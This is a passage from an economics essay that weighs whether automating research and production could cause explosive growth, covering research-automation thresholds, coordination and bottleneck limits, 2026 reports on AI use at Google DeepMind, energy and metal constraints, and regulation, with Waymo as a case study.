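| Where AI does the same share f of the work | Left side | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.48 × f | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 × f | 17% |
| Chip research alone | 5 × f | 20% |
| Software research alone | 1 × f | Just over 100% |
| Production alone | 1 × f | Just over 100% |
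| Other research alone | 0.48 × f | Out of reach |

Automating software research alone would narrowly fail to meet the condition. If AI did all of that research, the left side would be exactly one, and software would keep improving at a steady rate.

The thresholds are low mostly because of chips, which contribute 5 of the 7.48 points in the first row. If ideas in chip design became as hard to find as those in software, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 29%. The value of 0.2 for chips reflects decades when engineers could keep shrinking transistors, so it may be too low for the decades ahead.

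### Crossing the threshold is not a date

Davidson and colleagues call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising, however slowly, whereas the usual definition is growth of about 30% a year. Just above the threshold of 13 or 17%, the rate rises very slowly. AI already writes most of the code at some laboratories, which might suggest that the threshold has been passed, but passing it would not immediately bring growth of 30% a year.

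Chip research on its own is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose that chips improve by 35% a year when automation begins, that the number of human researchers stays the same, and that nothing else in the economy changes. The equations then reach infinity after this many years:

| AI's share of chip research | Years to infinity |
|---|---|
| 21% | 286 |
| 25% | 57 |
| 30% | 29 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 100% | 4 |

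Nobody would notice the first of these explosions. A forecast for the next few decades depends much more on how far automation gets beyond the threshold than on whether it has crossed it.

Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case well beyond the threshold, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else. This makes the left side 1.32. They set the starting pace from recent trends in AI progress, and the simulated economy reaches a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years.

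A rough calculation suggests why it takes so little time. When fS and βS are both one, the extra AI researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty of software research, so the pace of software progress depends only on the number and quality of chips. Suppose software efficiency initially triples each year and total chip capacity doubles every two years. After two years, software would be improving ninefold per year, rising to 81-fold after four years and more than 6,000-fold after six.

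By that time, software would be about 4 billion times as efficient as at the start. On Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, an AI equal to a person would need only about 230,000 operations a second, roughly the speed of a home computer in the early 1980s. It is hard to believe that software has that much room to improve, even though some of the progress might produce more able AI instead of AI that needs less computation. The equations, however, set no limit on how far software can improve. The first two or three years of such a simulation are therefore more believable than the date of the singularity, though even they depend on the assumption that software research is fully automated from the start.

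### How hard is software research?

An explosion in software alone would need no new chips, so it could happen faster than any other kind. Whether it is possible depends on which side of one βS falls. Here AI does all software research, the stock of chips is fixed, and software starts out tripling in efficiency each year:

| βS | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Infinite after 1.8 years |
| 0.8 | Infinite after 4.6 years |
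| 1 | Still tripling every year |
| 1.2 | Improvement slows to 61% a year after six years |
| 1.5 | Improvement slows to 29% a year after six years |

Feedback from chips and output makes the full model less sensitive. With 5% automation elsewhere, growth is explosive if βS is below about 1.5, though it would take longer than six years to approach infinity.

Economists usually estimate β by dividing the growth rate of research inputs by the growth rate of what the research improves. If software triples in efficiency each year while research inputs double, βS is 0.63, and if the inputs quadruple, it is 1.26. The estimate therefore depends on what counts as an input. AI laboratories have tended to expand computing power faster than staff, so counting only people gives a lower βS and a forecast of more explosive growth.

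It isn't obvious whether to count researchers or experiments. A million AI researchers could think of many experiments, but they would have to share the same chips to run them. If experiments are essential, more thinking is a poor substitute for them, and the simple condition no longer holds.

### When research tasks hold each other up

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the logic of weak links to research. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between tasks that machines do and tasks that people do. All the tasks are essential, and in the main examples the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Machines account for a third of spending at first, about the share of research spending that doesn't go on staff.

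Suppose that machines then become infinitely good at everything they already do. With the budget divided as before, research would go 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also move the money it spent on machines to the human tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5 and a total of 2.25. Jones works out other limits in the same way:

| What AI does infinitely well | Research speeds up by at most |
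|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 1.44 times |
| All of what machines do now | 2.25 times |
| That and 25% of people's research tasks | 4 times |
| That and 90% of people's research tasks | 225 times |

Research cannot speed up tenfold until AI takes over about half of what human researchers do, no matter how good it is at the tasks it has already taken over. But if machines cost as much per task as people, extending them to every remaining task would not speed up research at all.

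The evidence for an elasticity of 0.5 comes mainly from an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how researchers' individual contributions combine in hundreds of fields and found a median close to 0.5. That study compared teams of people, though, so it provides little direct evidence about machines. Jones also offers two more intuitive examples. Computers have made regressions almost effortless, yet economics has not advanced in proportion. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has not sped up drug design as a whole very much.

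These are good reasons to expect little from a tool that does one thing very well, but they are weaker evidence about AI that can take over most research tasks, where Jones's own limits on the gains run into the hundreds. Jones expects enormous gains in fields that are almost entirely thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and much smaller ones in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work. The economy as a whole would still depend most on the fields that advance slowest, which Jones calls a double bottleneck.

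Jones calculates the immediate effect of better AI on the speed of research, but an explosion also requires the feedback to stay strong. In Jones's model, making machines 1% more productive speeds up research by 1% times the share of the budget that goes to machines. This share therefore plays the role of f in the condition for explosive growth, but it doesn't stay constant when tasks are complements.

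In chip research, machines need a 20% share of the budget for the feedback loop to explode. If they start with a third, become 100 times as productive and take over no new tasks, their share falls to 5%, and the loop is too weak. If they did half the tasks at the start, they would have to do 91% of them to bring their share back to a third. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. As in the wider economy, the outcome then depends on how fast machines learn the remaining tasks.

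### A million researchers at once

A laboratory that automates every research task might still be slowed by work that can't be done in parallel. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two teams doing the same research are worth no more than one, whereas two factories making the same robot are worth twice as much as one. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work between them. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because the engineers have to try one change before they know what to try next.

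AI research has steps like this too. Many of the calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at a time but don't shorten any of them. Automated researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, and copies of one AI model tend to share blind spots. Trammell expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share all their results. That might greatly increase the number that can usefully work at once, but not without limit.

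Trammell therefore extends the usual growth model to include the technology for working in parallel. In this version, whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to coordinate them, limits progress. If coordination improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard model is right. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, research speeds up without accelerating indefinitely.

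This weakens the argument from past data for an explosion. In Trammell's model, software research still won't explode on a fixed stock of chips if software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, so that βS is above one, but a βS below one no longer guarantees an explosion. The estimates come from a period in which research teams grew gradually, so we can't infer from them what happens when the number of researchers rises a thousandfold in a year. Trammell still thinks an explosion in technology is probable. Researchers could learn more by giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents and seeing when adding agents stops helping.

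### What AI did for AI research in 2026

Google is a useful test because its executives and safety staff have described its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, very differently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was taking over some parts of it with people still involved. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's code, but only 11.9% of code changes in September needed very little human input, according to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*. People steered or contributed to the rest.

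Less than two months later, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress. He meant AI systems that help design, train and debug their successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. Kavukcuoglu also said that people would keep overseeing the process, according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

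Both accounts could be true. AI may have started to help more in October and November, and it can be a major factor in progress without making progress much faster than before. Four releases in seven weeks are weak evidence of acceleration, since a laboratory can release models more often without improving them faster. Either account could also be biased, since Kavukcuoglu was promoting Google's models and the October report assessed the risk of losing control of AI, where finding no acceleration is reassuring. The report is still the better evidence for the period up to September, because it covered the whole research process.

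A large speedup in one part of that process can produce only a small speedup overall. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described a complex code migration that went six times faster than it could have a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). If such work took up 30% of a project's time and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would go only 1.33 times as fast.

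Pichai said in October that Google was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement (RSI), while its co-founder Sergey Brin thought it was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* quotes both and also mentions interviews by the firm Gladstone AI in which most researchers expected RSI within three to 12 months. These opinions differ less than they seem to, because RSI can mean anything from agents that help with experiments to AI that needs no researchers. None of them gives a value for fS, which would have to be close to one for software research to take off by itself.

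The financial feedback loop has not closed either. In the model, AI raises output and the extra output pays for more chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI. But according to The Next Web, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, admitted that the industry's AI revenues do not yet sustain its investment, and described self-improving AI as a growing part of the case for investing.

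### Faster ideas and more machines

Better software can spread to every existing chip within days, but a better robot or chip design has no effect until a factory makes it. Trammell and Korinek distinguish machines that replicate themselves from machines that improve themselves. They conclude that replication alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automated research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. The condition for explosive growth supports this. Complete automation of production brings the left side to one, which gives the steady growth of the AK model, but complete automation of general research brings it only to 0.48.

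For the same reason, research on AI can bring the cost threshold forward by only a limited amount. Suppose a machine worker costs $500,000 a year, $400,000 for its AI and $100,000 for its body, and competes with a person who earns $60,000. If the AI gets 20% cheaper each year, the body gets 5% cheaper, and wages grow by 1.5%, the machine becomes the cheaper option after about 13 years. If automated research made the AI free tomorrow, that would still take almost eight years, because the body alone costs more than the person earns.

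Once research improves the bodies and factories as well, it can speed up replication. In the earlier one-industry example, inventions that halved the capital requirement would cut the doubling time from 14 months to less than seven. The doubling time would fall only as people or robots built new factories to replace the old ones.

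## Limits from energy and raw materials

Machines can build factories and better ideas can improve those factories, but neither can create more land or copper ore. Trammell and Korinek account for this limit by adding a fixed factor, an input that investment cannot increase, to a model of an economy in which machines can do all the work.

### One input that stays fixed

In this model, output is

Y = A × F(K, L)^a × W^(1−a)

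Here A is technology, F combines machines K and workers L, and W is the fixed factor, which Trammell and Korinek call land for short. The owners of W earn a share 1 − a of all income. If that share is 5%, doubling the machines in a fully automated economy raises output by about 93% instead of 100%.

Even such mild diminishing returns eventually stop growth unless technology keeps improving. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so the growth rate g equals the growth of A plus a × g. Solving for g gives

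g = growth of A/(1 − a)

If land earns 5% of income, long-run growth is 20 times the growth of technology. Today labour is the scarce input and capital earns about a third of income, so by the same formula long-run growth is only 1.5 times the growth of technology. If technology improves by 1% a year, automation therefore raises long-run growth from 1.5% to 20% a year.

Growth would take more than a century to slow to 20% a year. In the earlier one-industry example, where owners reinvest everything, growth starts at 60% a year. With a land share of 5% and technology improving by 1% a year, it falls to 49% after ten years, 43% after twenty and 25% after a century. A fixed factor of this kind rules out growth that accelerates forever, but growth stays fast for the first few decades.

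In models without a fixed factor such as land, more machines raise wages as long as machines are imperfect substitutes for people. If land is fixed and only machines improve, wages rise only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below one divided by land's share of income. That limit is 20 when land's share is 5%, and 5 when it is 20%. Under the same conditions, wages fall if machines are perfect substitutes for people.

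The results above assume an elasticity of substitution of one between land and everything else. If the elasticity is below one, making the fixed factor a gross complement, growth eventually stops. For example, if every machine needs a kilogram of some metal and the world has a fixed amount of it, another factory adds nothing once machines contain all the metal. If other inputs can partly replace the metal, output can rise somewhat further before it stops. The formula used earlier for free work gives the limit. For a resource that starts with 5% of income, output can grow at most 3.6-fold if the elasticity is 0.3, and 20-fold if it is 0.5.

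The resource's share of income would rise as output approached that limit. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would reach 10% when output had doubled and 50% when output had grown tenfold. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources earn less than 5% of income today and that this share is not appreciably rising. That is some evidence against a hard limit nearby, but it comes from a period in which miners and drillers have been able to extract more each decade, so we can't infer from it what would happen if they no longer could.

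### Waiting for electricity

Data centre builders already struggle to get enough power, though the world is not running out of energy. Building more factories ends a shortage of transformers, but it can't increase the amount of rich copper ore in the ground.

The consultancy Rystad Energy's *Demand surges, supply strains* (2026) puts the wait for a grid connection at five to seven years in key markets and the wait for a transformer at more than 160 weeks. Gas turbine makers' order books are full for three years. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts more than 2,500 gigawatts (GW) of projects waiting for a grid connection, including power plants, batteries and large users such as data centres.

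Developers have planned far more data-centre capacity in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland than the grids there can support, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of the IEA's World Energy Outlook 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency doesn't expect all of this capacity to be built. Some developers want to generate their own power instead. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026) reports that in August 2026 they were planning about 180 GW of gas plants for data centres in the United States alone, although late turbine deliveries will delay much of it.

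Data centres have grown quickly anyway. The estimated capacity of the 93 large AI sites that the IEA tracks rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The agency expects all data centres together to use 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, twice as much as now. That would be about 3% of the 32,402 TWh the world generated in 2025, a figure from Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026).

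An industrial explosion would need a much larger expansion. In Binder's model of the build-out, electricity and other utilities take four to five years to double for the first time, which is about 17% growth a year. World electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025, and the IEA forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). Even fast-growing countries are far below 17%. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts 5.5% growth in China and 7% in India this year.

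Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, expects the world to add 12,000 GW of generating capacity in the next ten years, compared with 5,000 GW in the last ten. That would more than double today's capacity of roughly 10,000 GW. Electricity output would grow more slowly, because much of the new capacity is solar, which produces less per gigawatt than coal or nuclear plants.

IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that more flexible connection rules and equipment that gets more out of existing lines could make room in the near term for up to 1,600 GW of the projects waiting to connect to the grid. Machine labour could help connect the rest by making transformers and stringing power lines, but it would not shorten the wait for permits.

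In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, raising the average wait for new structures from six months to two years lowers the calculated growth rate from 0.66 a year to 0.48, with factories running at emergency hours. Even if power lines took as long to build as they do now, growth would still be very fast by today's standards.

Binder assumes that a robot draws about 1 kilowatt and that its share of a server adds about 0.4. Running 20 million robots around the clock would then take 245 TWh a year, less than 1% of the electricity the world generates. Enough robots to match the whole human workforce, about 900 million, would use roughly a third of the world's electricity. If the AI needed a hundred times as much computing, the top of Carlsmith's range, 20 million robots would use more than a fifth.

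Electricity also has little effect on when a robot becomes cheaper than a worker. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run a robot costs about 14 cents an hour. A tenfold rise in the price of power would add $1.26 an hour, which is small next to an hourly wage of $30. Power shortages are therefore much more likely to delay when machine labour becomes abundant than when it becomes cheap.

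### Oil and its replacements

Binder expects oil to be the first important resource to run short. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that roughly a third of the oil used to date, some 500 billion barrels, went into making today's buildings, roads and machines. An economy four times the size would need three times as many in addition to those, and making them would take another 1,500 billion barrels, which is all the recoverable oil left.

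Even the first doubling would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, including transport and other uses during the build-out, and drillers would have to turn to more expensive sources. Oil from onshore fields in the Middle East breaks even at about $27 a barrel, compared with $65 for oil sands and $90 in the Arctic.

Natural gas and coal would last longer than oil. People have used only 16% of the recoverable natural gas, and Binder finds that geology would begin to limit its supply when the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal has no such limit within any plausible range.

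The oil estimate is rough because it assumes that future builders would use as much oil per machine as past builders did, but electric trucks and excavators would need less. Political events can also cut the oil supply long before reserves run low. About 20 million barrels a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz before this year's disruption, which the IEA calls the largest energy supply shock in history.

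An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly. Binder replaced all fuel in the input-output tables with electricity, assuming one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel, and recalculated the growth rate at emergency hours, before accounting for construction delays. The solar and nuclear figures use costs projected for 2030.

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
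|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, today's extraction costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas extraction needs five times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

These figures change Binder's main result, a doubling time of 9 to 14 months. That result allows for twice the usual capital in mining and fuel extraction, an adjustment that Binder also uses to represent the cost of switching to renewables. The table shows that a complete switch would cost much more. With solar power and Binder's usual construction delays, growth at emergency hours would be about 0.40 a year, so output would double about every 21 months. In August 2026, Binder acknowledged that electrification would bring doubling times "closer to two years than one".

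Even 21 months may be optimistic for solar. Four hours of battery storage is not enough to power a grid through the night, and Binder's figures leave out the extra transmission and backup that a real grid needs.

Solar power slows growth because nearly all its cost comes at the start, whereas a gas plant is cheap to build and burns fuel as it runs. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder measures this with payback time, the time an industry takes to produce as much of its own output as went into building it. If the payback time is T years, the industry cannot grow faster than 1/T a year. For electricity it is about a month today, but it would be 1.6 years if current solar panels supplied all the power. The industry then could not grow faster than 0.64 a year, however cheap everything else became.

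Binder thinks engineers could eventually remove this limit with panels built to last one year instead of 25. The proposed panel is a thin plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers spread over soil, with two layers of perovskite, a material that absorbs light well even when extremely thin. Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. Allowing for the factories and delays, Binder estimates that such a system could double in 9 to 23 days, depending on the design.

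This is a design on paper. Binder worked it out with the help of Claude, no company makes the panels at scale, and the catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The design is good evidence that physics allows much faster growth in energy supply than today's panels do. The figures for existing solar and nuclear technology are a better guide to the first doublings, when builders would have to use what factories can already make.

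### Copper

Copper is a good test of whether metals will run short, because it is essential for wiring and motors and its ores are getting poorer. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Halving the copper content doubles the rock that miners must dig and crush for each tonne of metal, so they also need roughly twice as much equipment per tonne.

People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use. Doubling everything built from it would therefore take about another 800 million tonnes. This table extends that calculation and adds Binder's estimates of how poor the ore would become:

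| Size of the economy | Additional copper needed | Grade of the poorest ore mined | Capital needed per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.8 billion tonnes | 0.37% | 1.35 times |
| 5 times | 3.2 billion tonnes | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 7.2 billion tonnes | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

Higher mining costs barely affect growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed twice as much capital, Binder's growth rate would fall from 0.788 to 0.786 a year. With five times as much capital, it would be 0.780. Allowing for realistic depletion of all metals lowers the growth rate by about 0.02.

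The last row of the table is much less reliable than the first two. Geologists put the world's copper resources at 5 to 6 billion tonnes, including undiscovered deposits, so an economy ten times larger that used copper as today's does would need more than there is. The usual methods of crushing ore and floating off the metal also stop being practical once the ore grade falls to about 0.2%.

When rock contains more than about 0.1% copper, the copper sits in separate mineral grains that miners can sort out. Below that level, its atoms are scattered through ordinary silicate crystals, and extracting them means breaking down the whole rock chemically. The geologist Brian Skinner called this the mineralogical barrier in 1976. Crossing it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy per tonne.

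Binder gives growth rates only up to a 20-fold rise in capital costs, but the rates follow a regular pattern. If that pattern continued, a hundredfold rise in costs would lower growth to about 0.63 a year and a thousandfold rise to about 0.22. Copper could therefore slow growth severely, but only after several doublings and only if manufacturers kept using as much of it as they do now.

Copper shortages probably wouldn't limit the growth of machine labour, because aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times as large. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, so the supply of ore is not an obstacle.

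Smelting aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne, but replacing all 23 million tonnes of copper mined each year with half that weight of aluminium would use only about 170 terawatt-hours, or 0.5% of the electricity the world generates. Because aluminium is such a good substitute, copper behaves much more like the 5% factor in Trammell and Korinek's model than like a strict complement.

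The speed of mining could be a bigger problem than the amount of ore. At today's rate, miners would need 35 years to produce 800 million tonnes of copper, and they would have to work 17 times as fast to do it in two. An automated economy could start with less, since much of the existing copper is in houses and consumer goods that it would not need to duplicate. But it would still have to open many mines quickly.

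### Rare earths

Most robots use strong permanent magnets in their motors, and the strongest magnets contain rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are fairly common despite the name. Mines produced about 390,000 tonnes of rare earth oxides in 2024, and known reserves exceed 90 million tonnes, enough for more than 200 years at that rate. Trammell and Korinek add that these metals are present in low concentrations almost everywhere in the Earth's crust, so a shortage should not hold back growth permanently if there is enough energy to extract them.

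Dysprosium has the tightest supply of these metals. Magnets that have to work at high temperatures contain 2 to 4% dysprosium, most of which comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Rare earths occur together in fixed proportions, so mining more dysprosium means digging up 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths, which may have few buyers.

If each of Binder's first 20 million robots contained 3 kilograms of magnets with 3% dysprosium, they would need 1,800 tonnes of dysprosium. Mining that much would also produce 90,000 to 180,000 tonnes of other rare earths. That is less than half of the world's annual rare earth production, so the first machine workforce would not exhaust the supply. Hundreds of millions of robots would need many new mines, or motors without dysprosium. Cheap ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so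 motors that use them are bulkier.

Governments can interrupt the supply much sooner. China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, and for magnets that contain them. Ford stopped a plant in Chicago for a week in May because it was short of magnets, and Elon Musk said the controls had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot.

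Export controls mainly affect where robots are built. Chinese firms already ship nearly all the world's humanoids and can buy magnets at home. Other countries have the ore to replace Chinese supplies, but they would need years to open mines and refineries, which could leave them several doublings behind.

### How far away are the physical limits?

Some critics think all these models give too little weight to nature. A standard growth model calculates output from capital and labour, and leaves out the energy that machines use and the heat and pollution they produce. The criticism is justified for the AK model but weaker for Binder's work, because the input-output tables record what every industry spends on fuel, electricity and metals.

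Those who expect explosive growth usually answer that the economy is very far from these limits. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that claims about physical limits often fail because current resource use is nowhere near them. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold.

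Binder's figures suggest a lower ceiling. Covering all the land on Earth with the thin panels would produce about 6,000 terawatts, or 330 times the present supply of 18 terawatts. Forethought's 3,000-fold figure would require counting the oceans, assuming much better panels or measuring today's supply more narrowly. The panels would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium sooner, at 100 terawatts, though seawater contains far more iodine and other panel designs could do without caesium.

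Fast growth would use up even a margin this large within decades. The table shows how soon an economy would reach various limits if its energy use doubled every two years:

| Limit | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the planet as much as doubled CO2 | 100 | 6.6 | 13 |
| Thin solar panels on all land | 330 | 8.4 | 17 |
| Forethought's estimate for solar | 3,000 | 11.6 | 23 |
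| All sunlight reaching the surface | 5,000 | 12.3 | 25 |

The reply that the limits are far away is therefore right about the first few doublings, which are enough to transform the economy. But it doesn't support decades of explosive growth in physical output on Earth unless machines start using much less energy for each thing they make.

Waste heat would cause problems first. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, currently about 20 terawatts. That is 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with the roughly 3 watts trapped by greenhouse gases from human activity. Using ten times as much energy would warm the planet by about 0.3°C, and using a hundred times as much would warm it by about 3°C, not counting any warming from greenhouse gases.

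How much energy people could use before waste heat became a serious problem depends on the source. A nuclear plant adds about three units of heat for every unit of electricity it produces. A solar panel uses sunlight that would have reached the ground anyway, so it adds heat only if it is darker than the surface it covers. On bright desert sand, a panel that produces 40 watts per square metre might absorb about 50 watts per square metre more than the sand did. Over dark ground, it would add almost no heat. Waste heat is therefore a serious objection to an economy a hundred times larger that runs on nuclear power, but a weaker one if that economy runs on solar.

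Carbon dioxide is a much more urgent problem. Fossil fuels now release about 38 billion tonnes of it a year. If emissions rose in step with output, they would be eight times as high after output had doubled three times, enough to warm the planet by another degree every seven years. Tom's Hardware reports that coal and gas supply close to 60% of data centres' electricity, and that the IEA expects the resulting emissions to rise by 70% by 2030.

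Binder's answer is to electrify and accept slower growth, but rising fuel costs alone would not force owners to switch. Even if oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, the economy would still grow faster on fossil fuels (0.58 a year) than on solar (0.45). After five years, a country that kept burning fossil fuels would have almost twice the industry of an equal rival that had switched to solar. Until solar or nuclear plants became much cheaper to build, only regulation would give the first country a strong reason to switch.

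## Limits from regulation and slow adoption

Governments can keep factory owners from using robots, just as they can make them give up coal. Most growth models leave regulation out, but modellers can represent it as a delay, an added cost or a lasting ban.

### Delay, cost and ban

Delaying the use of machine labour postpones fast growth. Suppose output grows by 2% a year until machines take over the work and by 30% a year afterwards, and a law delays the takeover by five years. Once the machines do take over, the economy reaches each level of output between four and five years late. While fast growth lasts, output at any date is also 3.4 times smaller than it would have been without the law.

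Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error", since nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair when forecasting a date, but the delay would matter much more to a government competing with another, because in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the output.

Added costs can delay the point at which a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. Suppose a machine does a job for $40,000 a year and gets 20% cheaper each year, while the worker earns $60,000 and gets a 1.5% raise each year. If insurance and inspections add $10,000 a year to the cost of the machine, firms still buy it at once. If they add $50,000, firms wait about four and a half years. If the law requires an attendant for every machine, paid the same wage as the worker, firms never switch.

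Costs also slow the multiplication of machines. In a simple model from Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, savings pay for machine workers and ordinary capital, and technology stands still. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of a machine worker and s is the share of output saved. With saving at 20%, the machine worker has to cost less than about $15,000. Their equations also imply that a rule doubling this cost would lower growth from 30% to about 18%, and that a tenfold rise would lower it to 6%.

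A lasting ban on machines in some tasks can cap output. Suppose the law reserves a tenth of all essential tasks for people, machines do the rest for almost nothing, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. The earlier formulas for tasks that machines never take over then imply that output can grow at most 27-fold if everyone may move into the reserved work and does it equally well. If only the people already doing that work may continue, the limit is 2.7-fold. A licence that keeps newcomers out therefore limits growth far more than a rule that only requires a human to do the work.

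### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the best test so far. They replace a worker on public roads, where regulators can stop them at short notice. The largest American operator is Waymo, a sister company of Google. The early dates in this table come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) and from Waymo (2020). The forecasting company FutureSearch collected the later figures.

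| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts its self-driving car project |
| October 2015 | First ride on public roads |
| October 2020 | Service opens to the public in Phoenix |
| April 2025 | 250,000 paid rides a week |
| March 2026 | 500,000 paid rides a week |
| November 2026 | About 4,500 cars and 6 million driverless miles a week |

Seventeen years after the project began, Waymo drives only roughly one in 10,000 of the miles Americans travel by car. The total is about 3 trillion miles a year, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo's mileage would have to double about 12 more times to reach half of that. If each doubling takes 11 months, as it did for rides up to March 2026, this would take another 11 years.

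Regulation probably caused little of the wait before 2020, because Arizona had welcomed tests of driverless cars since 2015 and the cars were not ready. Since then, they have built a good safety record. The Insurance Institute found that across 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own data cover 271 million miles up to June 2026 and show 82% fewer injury crashes.

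Some critics object that these comparisons set new cars full of sensors against an average fleet that includes old cars, so the results may mostly measure the benefit of automatic braking. That objection matters for judging the software, but a city deciding whether to allow the taxis should still compare them with the cars already on its streets.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo had begun freeway rides there in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction sites, and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed work zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. CBS News'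 *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can handle work zones and emergency vehicles.

Waymo went further than the order required and paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). It kept testing on freeways outside California with people behind the wheel. It also recalled its fleet after finding that its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times since the start of October. Three of these entries happened on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed its operations to avoid such closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

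In a growth model, this ban is a delay whose length depends on Waymo's engineers. It responded to a real fault that the safety statistics could not have revealed, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. City rides, which are most of the business, continued. But California has a lot of power over Waymo's business. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 driverless rides a week in the state in September, well over half of Waymo's total.

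Waymo is also behind its own plans. It wanted a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, but FutureSearch expects it to report about 650,000. It also reportedly wanted 8,000 cars by then and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

### Drivers and dockworkers

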